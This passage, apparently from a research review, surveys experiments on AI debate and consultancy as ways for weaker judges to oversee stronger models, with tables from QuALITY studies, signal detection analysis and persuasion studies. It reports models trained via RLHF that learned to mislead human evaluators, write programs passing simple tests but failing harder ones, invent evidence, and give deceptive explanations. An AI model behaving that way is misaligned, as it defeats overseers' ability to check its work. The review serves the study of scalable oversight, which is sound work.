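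The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, but then had only 90 seconds with the story, plus 30 seconds to finish answering. Judges rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They never saw the same question twice.

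The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, split by how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers called it the best distractor | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although the researchers conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Without the quotations-only condition, they would have seen accuracy rise from 68.0% with neither to 71.7% with both, and credited the arguments with a gain that came from the quotations.

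Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing argument, as debaters are supposed to do. Mistrust may also have played a part. Of 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. But these judges were no more or less accurate than the others. Judges who reported reading the quotations did better than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

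Lack of time is a weaker explanation. In pilot tests, changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds hardly affected accuracy, and the median judge with arguments finished in 57 seconds. The arguments did influence judges. Every ten extra words in an argument raised its answer's share of the verdicts by about 1.2 percentage points. But arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so the effect of length could not make verdicts more accurate.

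### Adding a reply

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers (10 or 12; the paper gives both numbers) to rebut the arguments from the first study. As in that study, they paid the writers for persuading the judges.

This time the judges were the better-performing 16 from a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies. They used a seven-point scale, with the midpoint counting as an abstention. In a comparison condition, judges saw the story and quotations but no arguments. The researchers also varied the bonuses. At first, abstaining paid off only for judges who were less than 60% sure, and later the threshold was 75%.

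These are the final verdicts, in percent.

| Incentive to abstain | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Weaker | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Stronger | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Stronger | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

With abstentions excluded, judges under the weaker incentive were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% of the time with them. Under the stronger incentive, they were right 83% of the time with or without arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect.

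Under the stronger incentive, judges who read arguments were more accurate after the replies, but most of that gain came from taking a second look at the question. Their verdicts were correct 60.6% of the time before the replies and 64.7% after them. Judges who read no arguments improved almost as much between their two verdicts, from 63.3% to 66.7%.

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments on a scale where 10 was the best argument possible, and both sides averaged above 7. They also found that at least 85% of the replies addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. Parrish and colleagues thought the questions themselves were a more likely explanation. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be partly right.

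The choice of judges may also have mattered. The researchers selected people who had done well in the pilot after reading the story, and gave them more time than most had needed in the pilot, so these judges had relatively little to gain from arguments.

### An adviser who may be wrong

Both 2022 studies tested whether arguments help, but neither could show whether an opponent makes an adviser safer to rely on. To test this, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a lone adviser, the consultant, defends the correct answer only half the time. The judge knows this and can question the consultant.

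The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound truthful. Accuracy with one adviser depends on how often the adviser is right:

accuracy = q × h + (1 − q) × d

Here q is the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the correct answer, h is the judge's accuracy in those cases, and d is the judge's accuracy in the others. In consultancy q is 0.5, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time.

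Michael and colleagues also used hard questions from QuALITY, but their judges could not open the story and saw only what the debaters wrote, including quotations that the software highlighted as genuine. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge asked questions and decided when to stop.

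| Arguers | Procedure | Sessions | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

When people did the arguing, judges were right ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, judges did about equally well with either procedure. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended a correct one. Human consultants who defended wrong answers deceived the judge 40% of the time.

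From that last figure, d is 60% for human consultants, so h must be about 88% to give an average of 74%. If consultants had been right 86% of the time, the formula would give 84%, the same as debate. This is only a rough estimate, because judges would also trust a more reliable consultant more. But it shows that debate's ten-point advantage depends on comparing it with consultants who are right only half the time.

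The scoring system revealed another weakness of consultancy. Judges reported a probability for each answer, and their score was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. Someone who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, while someone who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 or less. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in human consultancies. They were right in 74% of those consultancies, yet would have scored better by admitting from the outset that they had no idea.

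The study had no separate control group that judged without reading arguments. Judges stated a probability before reading anything, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. This suggests they knew little, but people who feel they are guessing can still be right more than half the time. The conditions also started at different times, with consultancy beginning in June 2023, four months into the project, and the mix of participants changed during the study. The comparison is therefore less reliable than a fully randomised one, although the researchers' partial checks supported it.

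### Debates between AI models, judged by people

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Each judged 47 questions in the main test, which produced 953 verdicts. In each of the three rounds, the two debaters could write up to 150 words each and the consultant up to 300, so the total word limit was the same. Judges could see which quotations a program had verified.

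| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This study is the only one of the four to report human accuracy with no arguments, with a single adviser and with two opponents. The 60% accuracy without arguments came from a separate experiment, in which people saw only the question and two answers and gave 480 verdicts on 24 other questions. Part of the 28-point gap between 60% and 88% could therefore come from differences in question difficulty. But debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across earlier experiments with GPT-4 models, each using different questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The 60% is also uncertain because it rests on only 24 questions. If verdicts on the same question were as correlated as in the earlier quiz calculation (ρ = 0.2), its 95% interval would run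 from about 50% to 70%, still far below 88%.

Khan and colleagues also examined what happens when debaters become more persuasive. For each turn, the debating model wrote up to 32 versions of its argument, and a second model, which had not seen the story, picked the most convincing one. In other variants, the debating model revised its argument after criticism. None of these selections used the correct answers. The researchers then ran a tournament among 20 debaters and rated them the way chess players are rated.

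When a debater argued against a copy of itself, AI judges were more accurate the more persuasive the debater was. Persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness made consultants with wrong answers more convincing relative to those with right answers, and accuracy fell.

There is less evidence from human judges. In an experiment with 32 questions, they were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, which had a higher rating. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though the AI judges' ratings implied that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 about 69% of the time. The models also differ in more than persuasive skill. For example, GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations. The human results therefore suggest that better debaters lead to more accurate verdicts,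 but they don't show that selection for persuasiveness was the cause.

### Why the results differ

Studies using the same collection of stories produced two null results and two successes. The figures below are for human judges, and those for the two-turn study are from when judges had the weaker incentive to abstain.

| Study | Access to the story | Exchange | Without arguments | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
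| Single arguments, 2022 | 90 seconds | One turn per side | 72–74%, with quotations | 68–72% |
| Arguments and replies, 2022 | 5 minutes | Two turns per side | 75%, with quotations | 72% |
| Human debaters, 2023 | None | 2.7 rounds on average | Not measured | 84% |
| AI debaters, 2024 | None | Three rounds | 60%, without quotations | 88% |

Michael and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to hiding the text from judges. Judges who can skim a story may learn more from it than from short arguments, and so give the arguments little attention, while those who cannot see the story have to rely on the debaters. This is plausible, but the 2022 judges could still have done much better. They were right about 70% to 75% of the time, while people with unlimited time answer 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly.

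The experiments also differed in what they gave the control group. Parrish and colleagues gave quotations to both groups, so their comparison isolates the effect of the arguments. The control group in Khan and colleagues' experiment got neither arguments nor quotations, so the 28-point difference combines the effects of both. Quotations also helped in the 2022 experiment, so the two results may conflict much less than they appear to.

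A test with an AI judge supports this reading. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when debaters could only quote from the story, less accurately when they could quote and argue, and least accurately when they could only argue. Arguing freely let the dishonest debater invent a different story. The researchers report no such test with people, so human judges may need the arguments to make sense of the quotations.

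Debate length is a less convincing explanation. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates people judged wrongly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other. They also suspect that debaters lie less when the judge can always ask for another round. But in Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. The chance to ask questions mattered even less, because people who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript.

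The skill of the arguers probably affects how much an opponent helps the judge. GPT-4 repeated itself and quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected its best arguments, and debate again did better than consultancy. Even then, poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. But lack of skill probably doesn't explain the 2022 results, because the researchers rated the writing highly.

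### When the judge can see everything

If debate is useful because of hidden text, it should fail when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Early results with AI judges fit that prediction. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, and it did worse on nine of them than when it answered without a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the Kenton paper's results as weak or null where the judge could see all the information.

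Elasky and colleagues' own experiments show that the prediction is too simple. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model, which sees the whole problem, judges whether the solution is correct. No model has to defend an assigned answer. In the consultancy used for comparison, the adviser also argues for its own solution.

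They score the judge by macro-F1 because plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything. For each kind of solution, correct or incorrect:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, accuracy is 75%. F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.43.

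The table shows how much debate gained over consultancy. It also shows, based on a review of the transcripts, how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Arguing model and judge | Task | Gain, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
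| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic had practically no advantage over the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Rebuttals after the first critique added no further benefit.

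Neither requirement was met in either of these pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The gain can also depend on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut the first gain in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Their explanation fits the studies with hidden stories. The debaters had read the text and the judges had not, so the debaters could better tell right answers from wrong ones, and verified quotations gave the judges something to check. The explanation fits the 2022 studies less well. The writers had read the whole story and presumably knew the answers better than judges who had 90 seconds, yet their arguments did not help.

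One possible reason is that the 2022 writers had to defend assigned answers. A critic who is free to agree or disagree reveals its opinion, which is useful if the critic is usually right. When two advocates are assigned sides, their positions reveal nothing about which answer is right, so the judge has to work it out from their arguments. Elasky and colleagues warn that their condition does not transfer neatly to debates with assigned positions, and they tested no people.

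### Which comparison supports which claim

The studies with human judges used different comparisons, and each supports a different claim.

| Claim | Comparison needed | Result with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a debate helps | Debate and no material at all | 88% and 60% in 2024 |
| Arguments help beyond the evidence they quote | Debate and quotations alone | No gain in either 2022 study |
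| An opponent makes advice more reliable | Debate and consultancy | 84% and 74% in 2023; 88% and 78% in 2024 |
| Better arguers lead to better verdicts | Stronger and weaker arguers in the same kind of debate | 84% with people and 78% with GPT-4 in 2023, not a significant difference; lower accuracy with weaker models in 2024 |

Comparing debate only with consultancy can't show whether debate helps more than reading no arguments. A dishonest consultant can make people less accurate than they would be alone, so accuracy could be higher with debate only because debate does less harm. In 2024, however, people with a consultant were 18 points more accurate than people with no arguments, even though the consultant was wrong half the time. Verified quotations may explain this, because they limit how much a dishonest consultant can mislead people.

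In the pilot for the two-turn study, some judges first gave a verdict from the quotations alone, before they could open the story, but Parrish and colleagues do not report how accurate those verdicts were. Khan and colleagues report no group that judged the 2024 debates from quotations alone. The arguments would have added about three points if such a group had reached 85% accuracy, and more than twenty if it had reached 65%. The researchers could have formed this group with little extra work by showing new judges only the verified quotations from the existing transcripts.

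## Telling arguments that help from arguments that only persuade

Comparing a debate with a no-argument control shows whether the debate as a whole helped people judge correctly, but not how each side's arguments affected them. Agents that persuade people regardless of the truth could do a lot of harm whenever one side's arguments go unanswered.

### One side at a time

A researcher can test for this by splitting judges at random into three groups. One group reads only the argument for the correct answer, another reads only the argument for the wrong answer, and the last reads nothing. If their verdict accuracies are c, w and n respectively, then:

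net gain = (c + w)/2 − n

Here are two invented cases, in percent.

| Arguments | No argument (n) | Correct side only (c) | Wrong side only (w) | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 85 | 35 | 0 |
| Milder | 60 | 75 | 55 | +5 |

The strong arguments shift 25 people in every hundred towards the truth and 25 away from it, so they do as much harm as good. The milder ones shift 15 towards the truth and only 5 away from it. A researcher who chose arguments by persuasive power, measured as the gap between c and w, would pick the strong ones because their gap is 50 points and the milder ones' gap is 20, even though only the milder ones do more good than harm.

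Everyone who reads an argument should get the same instructions, including a warning that the argument may support either answer. The test then resembles consultancy, where the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy accuracy estimates (c + w)/2. In the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, consultants produced a net gain of 18 points by this measure, although people with and without a consultant answered different questions.

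The formula gives equal weight to both sides because a debate always has one agent on each. In everyday use, people may meet correct arguments more often than wrong ones. If a share q of the arguments they read support the correct answer, the gain is qc + (1 − q)w − n, which is zero when:

q = (n − w)/(c − w)

The strong arguments therefore help only if more than 50% of the ones people read support the correct answer. The milder arguments help if more than 25% do.

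The gain also depends on what people already know. Suppose every argument, right or wrong, triples the odds that a reader chooses its answer. Where 80% of people would be right without arguments, c is 92% and w is 57%, for a net loss of 5 points. Where only 40% would be right, c is 67% and w is 18%, for a net gain of 2 points. Equally strong arguments do more harm where most people already know the answer, because more people can be persuaded to abandon it. Researchers should therefore compare two sets of arguments only on the same statements.

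### Why both sides together need their own test

The net gain does not predict how well people judge after reading both arguments. In the first invented case, 60% accuracy means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of a correct verdict. The correct side's argument multiplies these odds by 3.8, and the wrong side's divides them by 2.8. If the two effects simply combine, the odds become 2 to 1, and 67% of people who read both arguments will be right. Arguments that bring no net gain when read separately could then raise accuracy by seven points when read together. The same calculation gives 71% for the milder arguments.

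People may not combine arguments so neatly. They may side with the longer one, or give up on both when they conflict. They may also notice a flaw only after the opponent points it out, which is how debate is supposed to help. So the researcher needs a fourth group that reads both sides.

### Better judgment or readier agreement

An argument can also make people more inclined to say "true" without making them any better at telling true statements from false ones. Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. A hit is a true statement that a judge accepts, and a false alarm is a false statement that a judge accepts. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is:

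d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. If people accept true and false statements equally often, d′ is 0. Response bias is their general readiness to accept statements. A common measure of it is the criterion:

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2

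A criterion of 0 means no bias, and a negative one means people lean towards answering "true". Suppose arguments raise the hit rate from 60% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 40% to 63%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy if half the statements are true | Accuracy if 80% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without arguments | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| With arguments | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 58.5% | 71.4% |

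Before the arguments, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.25), and afterwards it is 0.84 − 0.33, about 0.51 in both cases. People are no better at telling true statements from false ones, but their accuracy rises by more than 11 points in a survey where 80% of the statements are true. A survey with equal numbers of true and false statements would not produce this false gain. In either survey, reporting hits and false alarms separately would show that people call more statements true after reading the arguments.

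The same method applies to the one-sided test if we count agreeing with a correct argument as a hit and agreeing with a wrong one as a false alarm. The hit rate is then c and the false-alarm rate is 1 − w. For the strong arguments in the first table, these are 85% and 65%, which gives a d′ of 0.65, compared with 0.51 for people who read nothing. The strong arguments contain some useful information, but they make readers so ready to agree that accuracy does not improve. Readers with the same sensitivity and no bias would be right 63% of the time, so a good warning might raise accuracy by a few percentage points.

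These calculations assume that people's impressions of true and false statements follow two normal curves of equal width. They also fail at the extremes. In a ten-statement quiz, if a respondent accepts all five true statements, the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. Researchers therefore need many statements per person, or a model that pools data across people while allowing for their different biases.

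### Evidence and explanations

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment close to the one-sided test. Each possible answer to a reading-comprehension question had its own agent, which picked the sentence from the passage that it predicted would most convince a question-answering model of that answer. People on Mechanical Turk then read only the question, the possible answers and that one sentence.

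The researchers used 100 questions from each of two collections and gathered five human responses for every combination of question, answer and agent. The table covers RACE, a set of English exams with four answers per question, and shows how often people chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support.

| Who picked the sentence | When that answer was right | When that answer was wrong |
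|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| The most persuasive agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| A person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

The agent was about as persuasive as a person doing the same task. It raised the share of people choosing the answer it supported by 22 points when that answer was right and by 15 points when it was wrong, nearly doubling the share who chose the wrong answer. These figures do not give w directly, because someone who rejects the wrong answer it supports may choose another wrong one. If the sentence drew people from the other answers in proportion to their popularity, w would be about 43%. There would then be a net gain of 6 points if half the sentences supported the right answer, but a net loss of 2 points if each of the four answers were equally likely to be supported.

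People did much better when they saw the sentences for all four answers together. With this agent's choices, they were right 71.6% of the time, 19 percentage points above people who read no sentences. But most of that gain may have come from reading relevant text. When a program picked sentences only for their similarity to the question, without favouring any answer, people were right 69.7% of the time. This result matches the 2022 reading experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations helped and arguments did not.

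The other collection, DREAM, has dialogues with three possible answers, and there the most persuasive agent was not the most helpful. An agent that consulted the larger of two language models got people to choose its answer 52.3% of the time, against 50.5% for one that consulted the smaller model. Yet when people saw the sentences for all the answers, they were right 75.0% of the time with the larger model's choices and 83.8% with the smaller's. Perez and colleagues explain that the larger model was better at finding support for wrong answers (38.7% against 34.6%) and worse at finding it for right ones (79.4% against 82.5%). With only 100 questions, part of this difference could be chance, but averaging over right and wrong answers would have hidden it.

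Unlike these agents, which could only quote, an AI adviser that explains its own recommendation can mislead people by making a mistake look reasoned. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and stated its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, with 84% correct on reviews and 65% on logic questions.

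On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its recommendation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. But for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The explanations had made people more likely to agree with the AI, much as in the signal detection example.

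On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people easily spotted the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to be wary. They had a chance to learn this because they found out after each answer whether they had been right. In a survey without feedback, people might trust explanations of wrong advice more.

Because the AI was right on 84% of the reviews, a one-point rise in people's accuracy when its advice was right offset a fall of more than five points when it was wrong. The same explanations would look worse in a test that gave right and wrong advice equal weight. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice but reduced the benefit of explanations when the advice was right. In the main study, it did no better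 overall than explaining only the recommended answer.

### Training a model to convince

Perez's agents selected existing text. Developers can also train a model to write convincing text, and the result depends on what else they reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. In each round, they trained a new verifier to recognise correct solutions, using examples from earlier rounds.

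In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. A wrong solution that scored well with the verifier divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and puts each flatmate's share at $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. Every other step is sound, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the mistake.

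In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgments in total. They judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so accepting more solutions could not by itself have made them more accurate. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and the model solved more problems. When the researchers instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became hard to follow and human accuracy fell.

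The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people with a one-minute limit became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning should have raised accuracy, but fatigue could have caused the whole decline. People in both studies saw only one solution at a time, so neither tested whether a reply from the helpful model would have exposed the mistake.

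In that experiment, the researchers knew the correct answers and used them in every reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the reward reflects only what seems right to people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, though an automated substitute usually provides the ratings.

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the models chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY, the collection used in the earlier debate studies, and argued for their choice. The researchers tried two rewards for this task, one that imitated human evaluations of arguments collected by Khan and colleagues and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the models wrote programs. The researchers rewarded programs that passed two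 simple tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs that way.

Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with access to the text and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose in every case.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
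|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If correctness had not changed, these figures would mean that nearly all the extra approval for programs went to wrong ones. For questions with the general reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval would have gone to wrong answers. With the reward that imitated evaluations of arguments, people would have approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which explains why they did worse than a coin toss.

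The change went beyond response bias. If people accepted correct programs as often as before, the rise in false alarms from 29.6% to 47.9% would lower d′ by about 0.5. People tried at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained model had learned to write tangled programs that passed such tests but failed on harder inputs. For question answering, it learned to invent more convincing evidence and to keep its false arguments consistent.

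Wen and colleagues found that training made the output more misleading, but they had no group that judged without arguments, so they can't show that people would have judged better without them. When they trained the models on actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often. A reward that imitated human judgments of arguments had taught a model to mislead people, which is a warning for any plan to let a model trained on human verdicts judge most debates. However, that model had no opponent to point out what it made up.

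### Studies of persuasion alone

Deceptive arguments can even persuade people more than honest ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their rating. Half the feedback was deceptive, but participants learned this only at the end.

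A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, although the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. They suggest the difference may arise because falsehoods are more novel or emotional.

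The rating scale offers a simpler explanation. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. If people already leaned towards the right answer, honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. The researchers could check this by comparing people who started at 3, the midpoint.

Danry and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe a false headline when the AI's explanation, even if true, would not have proved its verdict. So people can resist some bad arguments without an opponent's help. But those who considered themselves well informed about a false headline were more easily misled by a deceptive explanation. One example in the paper shows why someone should check the answer key. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and label an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders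 are orange.

Ratings of argument quality do not separate arguments that help from arguments that only persuade, because the better-rated argument can be the less persuasive one. Carro and colleagues found this in their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and other questions without correct answers. They first recorded the answer each AI debater gave consistently and treated it as the model's belief. Debaters won more often when they argued for that answer. But in direct comparisons of single arguments by the same model, the arguments against its belief were rated clearer and more relevant.

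The judges were language models, not people. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates, and GPT-5-chat compared the arguments. The contrast could therefore come from differences between the two models, or between judging a whole debate and judging one argument. Haiku also chose the same answer to a question in about 85% of its simultaneous debates, regardless of who was arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' opinions on many questions, the debaters would win more often when defending their own beliefs, even if their arguments were no better.

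Carro and colleagues say their results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They define lying as arguing against one's own belief, but the survey tests whether people reach the correct answer. In their experiment, a model that sincerely believed a falsehood would have the advantage when arguing for it.

The strongest evidence of how persuasive recent models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours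 on research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The amount of text seems to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. The researchers limited an AI to messages of about the same length and speed as the debaters' messages. This AI did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them, and 4.2 points worse than an AI without the limits. In the last experiment, AI systems raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

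Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion rather than accuracy because a policy proposal has no correct answer. The people in these conversations also heard only one side. Still, the result gives survey designers a reason to set length limits. An agent allowed to write five times as much as the other may win for that reason alone. Longer arguments also won more votes in the 2022 study of single arguments.

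### Whether a reply makes persuasion safe

Supporters of debate can accept almost all of this evidence. Nobody in the human experiments above could reply to an argument, and all but one experiment presented a single argument or adviser at a time. The exception was the test in which Perez and colleagues showed people sentences for every answer. If a false argument contains a flaw that a true one lacks, a skilled opponent can point it out, so more skill on both sides should help judges find the truth. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with AI judges, which became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive but less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive.

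This argument depends on the honest agent finding and explaining the flaw, and on the judge recognising that the explanation is right. In the 2022 experiment with replies, people judged no better with the arguments than without them. Length limits can also hurt the honest side, since refuting a one-sentence false claim may take a paragraph. People who can check the evidence may still fail to do so, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the evaluators had the text in front of them.

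A researcher could test which of these views is right by varying how persuasive the agents are and whether they can reply. The researcher would generate many arguments for each side, run a pilot to measure how persuasive each one is by itself, and build one set of debates from the less persuasive arguments and another from the more persuasive ones. Separate groups would read nothing, one side, both sides without replies, or both sides with replies. The table shows invented results for each view, in percent, assuming that people who read nothing are right 60% of the time.

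| Agents | One side only, averaged | Both sides, no replies | With replies, if they expose falsehoods | With replies, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less persuasive | 60 | 63 | 66 | 63 |
| More persuasive | 60 | 63 | 75 | 63 |

If arguments for the correct answer are more persuasive than arguments for a wrong one when an opponent can reply, accuracy in debates with replies should rise with the agents' skill, even where one-sided arguments produce no net gain. If accuracy stays level or falls, training agents to win debates would be risky even when they face an opponent. The survey needs a group that reads both sides without replies, because reading both sides may help by itself. This group should get a second look at the question and as much reading time as the group with replies, since a second look accounted for most of the improvement in the 2022 experiment.

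On some questions, the wrong side should have an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw the honest agent cannot identify. Otherwise, the experiment could show only that replies rebut ordinary falsehoods.

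## 2025 and 2026: prior beliefs and panels of judges

Average accuracy can hide the effect of arguments, because the people they correct offset the people they mislead.

In a 2026 study of little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to hold either a correct or a false belief about each technology, then had it judge debates. Debate raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 99.5% when the belief was correct and lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% when the belief was false. Average accuracy rose by only one point, from 51.5% to 52.5%, although debate had pushed the model strongly towards the belief it was assigned.

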